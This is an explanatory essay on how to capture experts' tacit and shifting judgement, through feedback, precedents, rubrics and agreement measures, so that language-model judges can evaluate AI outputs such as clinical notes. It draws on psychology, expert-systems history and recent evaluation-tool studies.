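# Capturing tacit and changing expert judgement to evaluate AI outputs

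## What expert judgement is, and why a written standard misses part of it

Language models now draft many documents that professionals would once have written, such as clinical notes, contract reviews and replies to customers. An *expert*, meaning a person with professional competence in the field, can usually tell whether a draft is good enough to use. Experts have no time to read every draft, so developers often use a second language model as a *judge*, which scores or accepts another system's outputs. The judge needs a *standard*, meaning whatever determines what counts as an acceptable output. The obvious way to provide one is to ask experts what they look for and write down their answers, but the written version tends to leave out part of their judgement.

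In *Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes*, presented at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Sebastian Fox (2026) showed a note that an AI system had written from a real consultation. It described a new headache, probably of the tension type, advised paracetamol and told the patient to come back if the pain did not settle. The patient, who was over 50, had also mentioned that her jaw ached when she chewed. Nothing in the note was false, but it left out the jaw pain. A new headache at that age with jaw pain on chewing points to giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness within days and requires steroids the same day.

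Fox trained as a doctor and now works for Composo, a company that sells evaluation of AI outputs. *Composo*, a page by the investor EWOR, lists him as a founder. He has a commercial reason to find written standards inadequate, and his account is the only source for both the consultation and its clinical interpretation.

A program that compares the note with the transcript would easily find the missing jaw pain, but it would also find the missing small talk, since any summary drops most of what people said. Fox sorts the errors of AI note-writing systems into things added, changed and dropped, and says the difficulty in all three groups is telling the differences that matter from those that do not. In another consultation, a patient could not say whether her headache had come on suddenly or gradually ("it just happened"), and the AI system wrote "abrupt, sudden onset", a warning sign for a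 bleed in the brain. The paraphrase is nearly right, but the clinical difference could send the whole investigation in another direction.

He calls the ability to make this distinction "taste", and describes it as tacit, contextual and moving. These are separate claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. An expert could have a standard that she can state in full but that changes every year, or one that never changes but that she cannot put into words.

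### Knowing without being able to tell

In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) observed that there are things "that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to say how. We recognise a familiar face, although any description we could give would fit millions of other people. Polanyi gave medical diagnosis as another example. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it to patients.

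Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. We attend to a whole, such as a face or a patient's condition, by relying on many particulars. While we rely on them, we do not attend to them, so we cannot report them. On this account, a doctor who sees that a note is unsafe is attending to the patient's situation, not to the details that led her to that judgement. To say which details they were, she has to turn her attention to them one by one. Polanyi thought this was partly possible. Studies of movement identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and to that extent explicit inference can replace tacit knowing. But the list of parts is never the whole skill, because the learner still has to discover how to combine them.

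He also remarked that definitions of things in the world ultimately rely on pointing at examples, and that the learner has to work out for himself what the teacher means by them. Anyone who teaches a judge by example relies on the judge to make a similar effort, and can't assume the judge will make it.

Polanyi mentioned in passing that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how he stays upright. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) examines this kind of mistake, reviewing a large body of experiments and adding several small ones. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. In another experiment,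 students made the opposite mistake. They read an extract from a novel, some with and some without a passage describing a baby's filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about what plausibly causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking. Their reports are therefore right when the true cause is conspicuous and plausible, and wrong when it is neither. Other psychologists later disputed this conclusion. In their new experiments, Nisbett and Wilson tested students and shoppers who had no professional standard to apply, and they admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own predictions of the effects were no better than the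 subjects' reports.

The theory suggests that experts will explain their own judgements correctly in some cases but not in others. A doctor who fails the headache note and cites the missing jaw pain is probably naming the real cause of her verdict, since the omission is conspicuous and a medically plausible reason to fail the note. If the note's length or its place in the pile also influenced her, she may never mention it. Her verdict and her reason are therefore separate pieces of evidence, and the reason can be wrong even when the verdict is sound.

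*Classification Accuracy* (Ben-David and Mandel, 1995) measured what people lose when they write their standard down. Business students graded about a hundred invented lecturers on a five-point scale, using four attributes such as teaching methodology and attitude towards students. They then wrote rules meant to reproduce their own grades. Most finished the grading in under twenty minutes, but most needed more than an hour to write the rules, which came to about thirteen per student. The researchers also fitted statistical models to 70 per cent of each student's grades and tested both the rules and the models on the other 30 per cent. The written rules had a mean squared error of 1.269, compared with 0.551 for a learner that works from stored examples, 0.533 for linear regression and 0.319 for neural networks. This means the rules typically missed by a little more than one grade and the neural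 networks by a little more than half a grade. For all fourteen students, the neural network was more accurate than the student's own rules.

The sample was small, with 14 students left of the 39 who had begun the exercise, and none was an expert. Ben-David and Mandel also accepted each student's first set of rules as final, whereas professionals who build such rules revise them many times. Even so, the task had only four inputs, and the students had been told that the goal was to match their own grades.

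### The same omission in two notes

Two cases from Fox's talk illustrate the contextual property. Two patients have blood in their urine, and the AI system has left where they went on holiday out of both notes. One had been to France and the other to Lake Malawi. Both need investigation, but contact with fresh water in sub-Saharan Africa makes schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection, the leading suspicion for the second patient. The omission therefore matters only in the second note, where it removes the evidence for the probable diagnosis.

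A *criterion* is one written statement that an output can meet or fail, and a *rubric* is a set of criteria, with weights or rules for combining them. Rubrics come from educational testing, where teachers use them to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how rubrics are used with language models, sets four requirements for a rubric. People must state its criteria in words, explicit relations must organise them, they must divide into mutually independent units, and an evaluator must be able to check each one reproducibly. In the most finely divided rubrics, which the survey calls atomic, every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

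Suppose two notes omit the patient's travel history, and the omission is trivial in one and dangerous in the other. If the criterion reads "the note keeps the patient's travel history", both notes fail and the judge treats the two omissions alike. If it reads "the note keeps any *relevant* travel history", it is correct for both patients, but the judge has to decide what is relevant without guidance. A conditional criterion separates the two cases by requiring that, if there is blood in the urine, the note keeps any history of contact with fresh water in regions where schistosomiasis occurs. This makes the criteria somewhat less independent, because the weight of one fact now depends on another.

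Fox says that a rubric written in advance holds "only the taste you could write down", but he states the rules about Lake Malawi and jaw pain in a sentence each, so neither example involves knowledge that is hard to put into words. The examples do support the claim that there is no evident limit to the number of such rules, and that people writing a rubric will usually think of one only after meeting a case that calls for it.

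### A standard that moves

Fox says the standard moves because the AI model changes, guidelines change, good doctors disagree with one another, and hospitals define things differently. When new evidence leads a professional body to revise a guideline, the standard itself changes, and doctors may reject notes they would have accepted a year before. A new institutional policy can have the same effect. A new version of the note-writing system may not change any doctor's mind, but it can make mistakes that the old version never made, and a rubric with no criterion for those mistakes is then incomplete.

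Disagreement between two doctors on the same afternoon is variation between people, not change over time, although the two can look much the same in a series of scores when the reviewers change. Fox gives no measurements of how quickly judgement changes over time.

A written rubric goes out of date unless somebody updates it. Stored examples do too, because a decision an expert made under last year's guideline remains in the store as a precedent.

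### What nobody has yet asked

The word "tacit" covers several obstacles, and they differ in how hard they are to remove. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, who came to the subject by studying how scientists learnt to build a new kind of laser, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to the person who knows something that the other needs to hear it, a situation Collins calls mismatched saliences.
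- *Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Science could in principle spell it out.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to the life of a social group, and Collins sees no way of making it explicit by steps from what we know now, though he does not rule out that somebody will find one.

All three kinds feel the same to a person who lacks them, and they mostly occur together. Collins's example of a master baker resembles the problem of judging AI outputs. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but Collins holds that they cannot judge how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that limit belongs to the community that bakes and eats the bread. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, disputes that a distinct collective kind exists, arguing that Collins's evidence shows only that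 people interact and that nothing irreducibly collective follows from it.

Bodily skill matters little to someone building a judge of written documents, but relational tacit knowledge matters a great deal, and it gives a sceptic about tacit judgement a strong case. The sceptic thinks much of what people call tacit is just knowledge that nobody has asked for. The doctor never listed "keep the jaw pain" as a requirement because she didn't think a note-writing system would drop it. She would have stated the rule at once if somebody had shown her the note. A defender of tacit judgement can point to Ben-David and Mandel's students, who tried for an hour or more to answer when the researchers did ask. The sceptic can reply that nobody showed the students the cases in which their rules went wrong.

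People who built expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, called this problem knowledge acquisition. Their programs reasoned from "if–then" rules that somebody had to get from a specialist, and the work was slow and costly because specialists found it hard to explain their decisions. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the specialist "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but he also reported that a patient second person could uncover this knowledge by working through many specific problems. His example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. Engineers working with one lung physiologist drew up 55 rules, none of them in any medical textbook, from a hundred chosen cases. As they ran more cases, the physiologist was sometimes surprised by gaps and contradictions in his own knowledge, and he and the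 engineers added rules to fix them. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with expert diagnoses about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match was required. The work took under fifty hours of the expert's time. Questioning specialists did not always produce the best rules. Ben-David and Mandel recount that Michalski and Chilausky found in 1980 that rules a program had learnt from examples of soybean disease classified better than rules drawn from specialists, although the program had some expert knowledge built into it.

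PUFF is good evidence for the sceptic, though it dealt with a narrow task whose inputs were mostly numbers from an instrument. It also shows that experts have to be questioned about cases, and then about the program's failures on further cases. General questions about method would not have produced the 55 rules. None of these studies measures how much of a professional's standard for free text would remain unstated after questioning of that sort. Until somebody has tried it in a given field, it is hard to tell whether an expert can't state her standard or hasn't been asked properly, and the second explanation is easier to test.

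### Materials for the judge, and a measure of agreement

*Tacit judgement* can therefore be defined as the part of an expert's standard that the expert applies but cannot fully state. This definition leaves open whether better questions would help the expert state more of it. Someone building an evaluation has three sources besides a rubric written in advance.

Feedback consists of experts' comments, corrections and scores on real outputs. It should supply the distinctions that experts notice in a particular case but would not have thought to list. A *precedent* is a past output or case stored with the expert's decision and, where available, the reason. Precedents should show how much a given detail mattered in circumstances like those of the new case. *Reference material* consists of the guidelines, policies and handbooks that a builder gives the judge as authority. It should supply the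 rules that currently bind the experts themselves. Fox recommends drawing on all three afresh for each output, after finding serious errors in many notes that his own strong rubric-based judge had accepted.

To find out whether such material brings a judge closer to the experts, one needs a measure of agreement, and the raw percentage misleads. Suppose that a doctor accepts 90 notes out of 100 and rejects 10. A judge that accepts everything without reading it will agree with her on 90 per cent of the notes. *Kappa* removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

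kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater gives each verdict. The doctor accepts 90 per cent of the notes and the idle judge accepts 100 per cent, so by chance they would both accept 0.9 × 1.0 of the notes and both reject 0.1 × 0, which makes 0.9 in all. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9), or zero. A second judge also rejects 10 notes, five of them the same as the doctor's. It too agrees with her on 90 per cent, since they both accept 85 notes and both reject five. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, about 0.44. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

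This simple form of kappa weights every disagreement equally. Accepting the headache note lowers a judge's score as much as rejecting a harmless note because it leaves out a holiday in France.

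## Collecting judgement from experts who review real outputs

The engineers who built the program PUFF got their rules by taking a physician through a hundred cases and going back to him when it failed on others. Evaluators can learn an expert's standard for AI outputs in much the same way. They choose some outputs, show each one to an expert, record her judgement, and group the faults she finds.

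### What to show the expert and what to ask her

The expert needs the source material as well as the output, because many faults can't be seen in the output alone. Fox describes a consultation in which a doctor suggested tests, the patient asked to try antibiotics first, and they agreed to postpone the tests. The AI-written note listed tests to arrange that day. The note reads well, and a reviewer who searched the transcript for tests would find them mentioned. To catch the error, she has to follow the conversation to the point where the doctor and patient changed the plan.

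For each output she then gives a verdict, a comment on anything she noticed, a correction that would make the output acceptable, and the reason the fault mattered. For example, she rejects the headache note that left out the jaw pain, perhaps with the comment "nothing about the jaw". Her correction puts the symptom back, and her reason is that it pointed to giant cell arteritis. Without the reason, a reader who isn't a doctor could not tell which other omissions are equally serious. Comments on accepted outputs are also useful because they show which differences the expert saw and let pass.

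Fox divides the work into three stages: discovery, capture and calibration. In discovery, the builder runs the system, reviews its real outputs, and groups and names the recurring faults. In capture, clinicians comment on real outputs, giving reasons and corrections along with scores. Fox thinks a few focused hours are enough to begin, and that free-form comments are the easiest place to start. In calibration, which later sections cover, the judge receives the past decisions and reference documents relevant to each new output. The stages repeat as new faults appear. The groups of faults are meant to help the builder decide what to ask the experts about and how to index the cases, not to serve as a checklist for the judge.

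In this scheme, discovery comes before capture. This order works for Fox because he is a doctor and can recognise a dangerous note himself. A builder without medical training would not have noticed the missing jaw pain. In most fields, experts will have to take part in discovery as well as capture.

Fox insists on real outputs because invented test cases cover only failures that somebody has already imagined, and the most unexpected failures are often the damaging ones. This is plausible, though he doesn't report how many faults real outputs revealed that invented cases missed. Real material can also be hard to get. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a three-person team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise university teachers. The team wanted to record real consultations between teachers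 and advisers, both as training data and as a reference for evaluation, but decided against it because recording would have changed the conversations and might have damaged the trust they depended on. Instead, 18 experts produced more than 130 dialogues by typing replies to a simulated teacher. A team that can't use real inputs can still run its real system on staged ones and see genuine failures, but only in situations it thought to stage.

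### Why experts revise their criteria while grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that the people they watched needed criteria to grade outputs, but worked out those criteria by grading. The researchers called this *criteria drift*. Evaluators revise their criteria while they grade because they learn from the outputs what matters.

The study tested EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. A language model proposes criteria, and the user edits them. The model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as program code and some as instructions to a judge. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool keeps the candidates that best match those grades. Nine people who build products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. They worked with GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs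 for 100 tweets. For each tweet, GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or things and written a sentence about each.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of them were. The instructions had told the model not to extract hashtags, and another participant could not decide whether outputs broke that rule if they listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Several people went back and changed their earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output without thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those two grades reflected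 a standard the participant no longer held.

The two kinds of revision deserve different treatment. Adding a criterion for an unforeseen fault seems to express what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because the grader would have stated the rule earlier if the case had occurred to her. Changing a criterion from "all" to "most" is more worrying, because the grader has relaxed the standard to fit what the system tends to produce. That may be sensible for names in tweets. But a doctor who has read thirty notes that omit allergies might also stop rejecting notes for that omission, and a judge should not learn this from her.

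Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled in longer sessions, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep unsettling the rules. The study can't confirm this, since the sessions were short and few participants repeated the process. The participants were also developers working on somebody else's tweets. A dietitian or lawyer with years of settled practice might revise their criteria less.

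### A better standard, or a reaction to the examples?

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five registered dietitians, five licensed mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received dietary advice or tutoring. Each participant worked through three scenarios, such as a request for dietary advice from a woman with Crohn's disease. They wrote criteria for judging answers after reading only the prompt, which took about ten minutes, and then added to or revised them after reading answers from three language models. Five models also wrote criteria before and after seeing the same answers.

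Before seeing any answers, the experts drew on professional knowledge that the prompt did not contain. One dietitian required cereals to provide less than 20 per cent of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10 per cent for fibre and protein. The lay users cared more about layout, plain language and whether they could afford the food. The models mostly restated the prompt.

Seeing the answers changed what the experts wrote about. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, but afterwards they wrote 4.2 each on average. Criteria about visual formatting rose from none to 1.4, while criteria asking for follow-up questions to the client fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete outputs may have narrowed the participants' attention. The fall could also be due to how criteria were counted. The second count covers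 only criteria that people added or revised, so a dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions had no reason to write that criterion again.

Many of the new criteria responded to a fault in an answer. When one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian wrote that answers should include neither. Other criteria were based on something an answer had done well. After reading an answer that began by saying a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say right away whether a product was ideal. Experts, lay users and models wrote more similar criteria at this stage because they were all describing features of the same three answers. But the models did not add criteria for what was missing. One model's criterion required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian who had read the same answers wrote that they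 should not use the term "glycaemic index" at all.

This led the researchers to ask how much of the drift was genuine and how much was overfitting, the machine learning term for when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Their design can't separate the two, because no group wrote a second list without seeing answers and nobody applied the revised criteria to fresh ones. In the diet example, "No paleo diet, no carb cycling" fits the answers on the screen but would let through the next fad. If the builder asks the dietitian for her reason, she may supply the general rule behind the two names. The builder can then try that rule on a new batch of answers, preferably from another model. The rule should still pick out answers she dislikes if it is part of her standard, but it will rarely apply if it only describes three particular answers.

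Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs and then, if money allows, return to review outputs slowly, marking errors and missing information. They worry that quick grading pushes experts to react to whatever is on the screen. Some EvalGen participants wanted the opposite order. One who had not graded first said the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. An expert can do both by writing a first list, keeping it, and noting which output prompted each later change. Szymanski and colleagues have not tried their procedure in practice and did not test whether anybody's criteria made a judge more accurate.

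### Attune: criteria from comparisons

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a later tool from several of the EvalGen researchers that scores large sets of texts, such as essays or patient records, without anyone having to write criteria in advance. A language model compares the texts two at a time, chooses the one that deserves the higher score, and gives reasons. Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. It then writes rules describing what the texts at each score have in common. The model therefore drafts the standard, and the expert corrects it by moving a text to a different score, editing a rule, or typing an instruction. Attune treats each corrected score as fixed and works out the rest again.

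The researchers tested Attune on 86 simulated casualty records that clinicians had scored for severity from 1 to 4. Without feedback, Attune matched the clinicians' score exactly for 60 per cent of the records. One example for each score raised this to 63 per cent, and written scoring guidelines raised it to 86 per cent. An ordinary scoring prompt, tuned automatically with the same feedback, reached 46 per cent with the examples and 78 per cent with the guidelines. On 500 student essays, Attune matched the human score for 18 per cent without feedback, 43 per cent with one example per score, and 58 per cent with the guidelines. Attune made better use of both kinds of feedback than the prompt did. The more useful result for collecting expert judgement may be that the guidelines helped more than the examples did on both tasks. This supports sceptics who think experts could state much of their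 standard. The comparison is limited, because there were only four or six examples and the researchers matched the guidelines to Attune's criteria by hand.

Eight experts in health care, law, education and AI evaluation also used Attune for an hour each. As a check, they scored between three and eight texts themselves. Five added one or two criteria and five deleted up to three. An emergency surgeon added the patient's age after noticing that the same blood loss is more serious in a child. On average, the experts rated both the quality of the scores and their control over the scores at 4.0 out of 5. They used only Attune, so we can't tell from these ratings whether an expert starting from a blank page would have produced a better standard.

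The experts may have trusted the criteria too soon. Most checked the list once and rarely went back to it. Some added a criterion, saw that it was false for every text, and concluded that the original list was complete. But Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only features that the texts exhibit. If two clinical notes both leave out the jaw pain, comparing them will not reveal the omission unless the transcripts are included. The researchers also warn that the model's reasons are after-the-fact rationalisations. They treat the criteria as a way to adjust the scores and do not claim that the criteria explain how the model reached its choices.

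### What each form of feedback reveals and costs

| Form of feedback | What it reveals | What it leaves unclear | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict or score | How often outputs fail, and how often experts agree | Which fault decided the matter | Least writing for the expert |
| Choice between two outputs | Small differences in quality | Whether either output is acceptable | Two outputs to read each time, and many possible pairs |
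| Free comment | Faults and distinctions that nobody asked about | Whether the expert missed a fault she doesn't mention, or saw it and didn't mind | Some writing for the expert, then sorting for the builder |
| Correction | What an acceptable output would contain, including whatever was missing | Which changes were essential and which were matters of style | Probably the most expert time |

None of these studies timed the four forms against one another, so the order of cost is an estimate.

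A bare verdict is quick to give but hard to learn from. EvalGen takes a thumbs-up to mean that the output meets every criterion, which may be more than the grader intended. Three of the nine participants found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind while giving a single grade. In a separate test, two of the researchers graded outputs from a system that extracted facts from doctor–patient calls. Using three criteria and 16 of those grades, EvalGen selected checks that caught only a third of the 27 bad outputs and wrongly failed about a tenth of the good ones.

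Asking experts to choose between two outputs works well when all the outputs are roughly acceptable. Chopra and colleagues cite several papers in which relative judgements gave more consistent rankings than scores did, which is why Attune relies on comparisons. But comparing every pair among 60 outputs takes 1,770 comparisons, which is feasible for a model but not for an expert. The bigger drawback for safety is that an expert who has to choose between two notes that both omit the jaw pain will pick the better-written one, even though both are dangerous.

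Experts tire of giving detailed feedback. In the chatbot project that Szymanski and colleagues observed, the team asked experts to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and justify a rating for each. The experts found this too tedious, so the developers, who admitted they were not experts in teaching, took over the rating. Workshops went better. The team held three 90-minute sessions, each with two paid experts, who revised draft criteria and compared them with the judge's scores. The experts still made mostly small edits, because they could not immediately see how new wording would change the scores.

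A sensible compromise is to ask the expert for a verdict on every output, a comment when something stands out, and a correction and a reason only for outputs she rejects or hesitates over. She should give her verdict before she sees what the judge or a colleague decided, because otherwise she may just agree with it.

### How the collection goes wrong

Some faults will be too rare to turn up in a small sample. Fox cites a large study, which he does not name, in which about one AI-written note in 20 had an error that could seriously harm the patient. A random sample of 60 notes would contain about three such errors, and would contain none less than 5 per cent of the time. But these errors are of many kinds, and if one kind occurs in one note out of 100, a sample of 60 has a 55 per cent chance of missing it. The builder would need about 300 notes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

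The builder can suspect that the sample has missed some faults when many of the faults found appeared only once, or when users complain about something that fits none of the groups. It helps to add some outputs chosen for their risk, such as notes of consultations in which the patient mentioned a warning sign. The sample should also include some outputs that an existing judge has accepted. Fox found that one in five of the notes his rubric-based judge had passed still contained a serious error. EvalGen uses existing checks and earlier grades to select outputs that are probably bad for grading, so it may miss a fault that no check covers. Any calculation of how common a fault is has to exclude hand-picked outputs.

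Omissions are difficult for a different reason. The sample includes notes that leave out important facts, but an expert can overlook the gap because the note is fluent and nothing on the page draws her attention to it. A builder can see this happening when two experts read the same note, only one mentions the gap, and the other agrees as soon as she hears of it. The builder can also delete an important fact from copies of a few good notes and count how many reviewers notice. To catch more omissions, the expert could read the transcript first and list what the note must contain before she opens it. This applies the advice of Szymanski and colleagues to a single case. Nobody in these studies tried it, and it takes time, so it may be practical only for part of the sample.

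Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that an expert may also invent a reason after reaching her verdict, without realizing it. One sign of this is that she applies the reason inconsistently. For example, she rejects a note because it lacks a date for the next appointment, then accepts a similar note that lacks one too. A medical difference between the two cases may explain this, so the first step is to ask her. The builder can also fix only the fault she named and show her the note again later. If she still rejects it, something else contributed to her verdict. Asking her to mark passages as she reads gives a record that doesn't depend on her explanation, although marking them may change how she reads.

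Finally, experts may judge the first outputs by a different standard from the last. An expert in the Attune study said that without a rubric drawn from the essays, "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays". Builders can detect this by comparing early and late verdicts, provided each expert received the outputs in a different random order, since otherwise the first few may simply have been worse. The usual remedy is for experts to regrade the first batch at the end, without seeing their earlier verdicts. Shankar and colleagues recommend regrading whenever the criteria change. Builders should also tell experts at the outset that they are free to contradict their earlier verdicts, so that nobody gives a grade they think is wrong just to be consistent. Changes over weeks or years need other methods, which a later section describes.

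### An invented example: three doctors and 60 notes

Suppose a group of clinics wants to evaluate its note-writing system, and Dr Ames, Dr Bello and Dr Costa agree to help. All the figures here are made up. The builder draws 60 notes at random from the past month. All three doctors grade the same 20 and divide the other 40 between them, so each grades 33 or 34 notes. At six minutes per grading, the 100 gradings take ten hours, compared with 18 if every doctor graded every note. The builder scatters the shared notes through each doctor's pile. If the shared notes came first, the builder would be comparing the doctors only on their earliest gradings, when their standards are least settled.

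The three doctors agree about 14 of the 20 shared notes and disagree about six. The builder shows them one another's comments on those six. In three cases, whoever accepted the note says at once that she had missed an omission. In two, all three doctors see the same fault, but only Dr Bello thinks it is serious. She rejects any note that doesn't say when the patient should come back. The sixth disagreement remains unexplained. The builder should correct the verdicts on the three notes with missed omissions. These mistakes suggest that the doctors also missed omissions in the 40 notes that only one of them read. Dr Bello applies a different standard from the other two, so the builder should record both positions. Twenty notes are too few to say how often these doctors agree in general. They agreed on 70 per cent of this sample, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under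 half to about 85 per cent.

The 40 notes with a single reader add variety. The doctors find 30 faults across all 60 notes, and the builder sorts them into nine groups. Four of these groups appear only in the single-reader notes, so reviewing the 20 shared notes alone would have missed them. Three of the nine groups contain just one fault. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule of thumb, uses the share of faults that are the only one of their kind as the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind. That share is three in 30, so roughly one in ten of the next faults would belong to no existing group, which is a good reason to review another batch. The 40 notes can't show whether a second doctor would have agreed with the verdicts, so the builder sends those with the four new kinds of fault to another of the three doctors.

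At the end, each doctor regrades the first five notes in her pile, which adds an hour and a half in total. Dr Bello and Dr Costa change nothing. Dr Ames now accepts three notes that she had rejected for clumsy wording, so she regrades the next five and carries on until her verdicts stop changing. The builder keeps both sets of verdicts and asks her why they changed. She may have decided, after seeing worse notes, that wording doesn't matter to patients, in which case the builder should use the later verdicts. If she had only got used to the way the system writes, the earlier ones may be closer to her standard.

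## Turning experts' comments and scores into written criteria

After a review, a builder has to turn the expert's comments, corrections and verdicts on a few dozen outputs into instructions for a judge. The usual method is to read the comments, sort them into groups, and write a criterion for each group. The resulting criteria may not match what the expert actually does, so the builder can test whether a model given the criteria predicts the expert's comments on new documents. If the expert has also given scores, the builder can calculate how much weight she puts on each quality.

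### From comments to a rubric

Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, start from documents on which a reviewer has written comments, each attached to a quoted passage. They reason that if a rubric captures the reviewer's standard, a language model holding that rubric should be able to guess what she wrote about a given passage. Their method works like this:

1. A model reads the comments on a set of training documents and drafts a rubric. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise, and how it differs from similar criteria, and gives examples of real passages with their comments.
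2. The model receives a document, a quoted passage and the rubric. It writes the comment it expects the reviewer to have made and lists the criteria it used.
3. The model then compares the predicted comment with the real one and gives a score from 0 to 10, with reasons. A high score requires the same concern at the same level of detail, with no unrelated criticism.
4. Using these results, the model revises the rubric. It can add a criterion for a concern the rubric missed, split one that is too broad, clarify when one applies, or merge duplicates.
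5. Steps 2 to 4 run for ten rounds. The researchers keep the version that predicts best on a second set of documents and test it on a third.

In step 4, the model receives each prediction with the criteria used to make it, so it can trace a wrong comment to the criterion that caused it.

One task used a single reviewer's comments on students' research proposals. When a student planned to recruit 50 healthcare and 50 education professionals, the reviewer asked "Why 50?" and called the number unrealistic for a bachelor's thesis. Under the first rubric, which had five criteria, this counted as missing detail about methods. The final rubric had nine criteria, and the one on methods also covered whether the plan was feasible. The new criteria included one for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them and one for things the reviewer tended to praise.

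The table shows the average scores on the test documents. The column for the constructed tasks is an average calculated from the published results.

| What the model had | Proposals | Essays | Seven constructed tasks | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 3.00 | 7.98 | 2.16 | 2.90 |
| Three similar past comments | 3.05 | 8.39 | 3.48 | 3.97 |
| First rubric | 3.21 | 8.54 | 4.31 | 4.66 |
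| Revised rubric | 3.42 | 8.71 | 4.60 | 4.93 |

Most of the improvement came from having any rubric at all, and revising it added about a quarter of a point. The revised rubric did better than three past comments that a search had selected as similar, though a later section covers stronger ways of using past cases.

Only the proposals and the essays had comments from real reviewers. For the other seven tasks, a language model wrote both the documents and the comments, basing the comments on an existing rubric. On those seven tasks, the revised rubric raised the score by about 2.4 points, compared with 0.4 on the proposals and 0.7 on the essays. This pattern is consistent with the method being good at recovering an existing rubric, but it is weaker evidence that the method can recover a standard nobody has written down. The proposal test also used only 43 comments on three documents, and scores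 varied so much between runs that its gain could be due to chance.

One poor prediction, which scored 3 out of 10, concerned a student's claim that a certain kind of model needed a great deal of computing power. The reviewer pointed out that training needs the power but deployment does not, and asked whether that was actually an advantage. The predicted comment only approved of the student for acknowledging the constraint. Making the reviewer's comment requires knowing how such models work, and a rubric's general criterion about research proposals does not supply that knowledge.

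On the constructed tasks, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the learned rubrics with the originals. A model rated how much of the original each rubric covered, and revision raised the average from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10. The rating for avoiding excessive or inappropriate criteria fell slightly, from 7.99 to 7.80, so a builder using this method should expect to delete some criteria by hand. The scores in the table also come from a model, and the researchers say somebody still needs to check them against human judgement.

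The method also doesn't test whether a judge with the rubric would have noticed a fault unaided, because it shows the model which passage the reviewer commented on. Omissions from clinical notes pose another problem, since they have no passage to comment on. If the note leaves out the jaw pain, the doctor could instead attach her comment to the line in the transcript where the patient mentions it, and the model would then predict comments on the transcript. Nobody has tested this variation.

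### Learning criteria from preferences

Comments show which faults an expert notices but give little information about how she weighs them against each other. In the examples Yoshida and colleagues give from the proposal rubric, a proposal loses one point for each fault, whether it is a missing citation or an unworkable method. Preferences provide some of this information, because a person who chooses between two answers with different faults has decided which faults matter more.

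Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, learn both criteria and weights from such choices. A language model looks at pairs of answers and proposes criteria that would separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. These go into a shared bank. A small neural network learns which criteria are relevant to which prompts, and each criterion gets a weight. The preferred answer's lead over the other is

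lead = sum over all criteria of (relevance to the prompt × weight × how far the criterion favours the preferred answer)

Training adjusts the relevance and the weights to make this lead positive on as many pairs as possible. The method then focuses on the pairs it gets wrong or only just gets right. For each, a model writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one, and proposes more criteria to tell the two answers apart. The name comes from support vector machines, which are classifiers whose boundary depends only on the cases closest to it.

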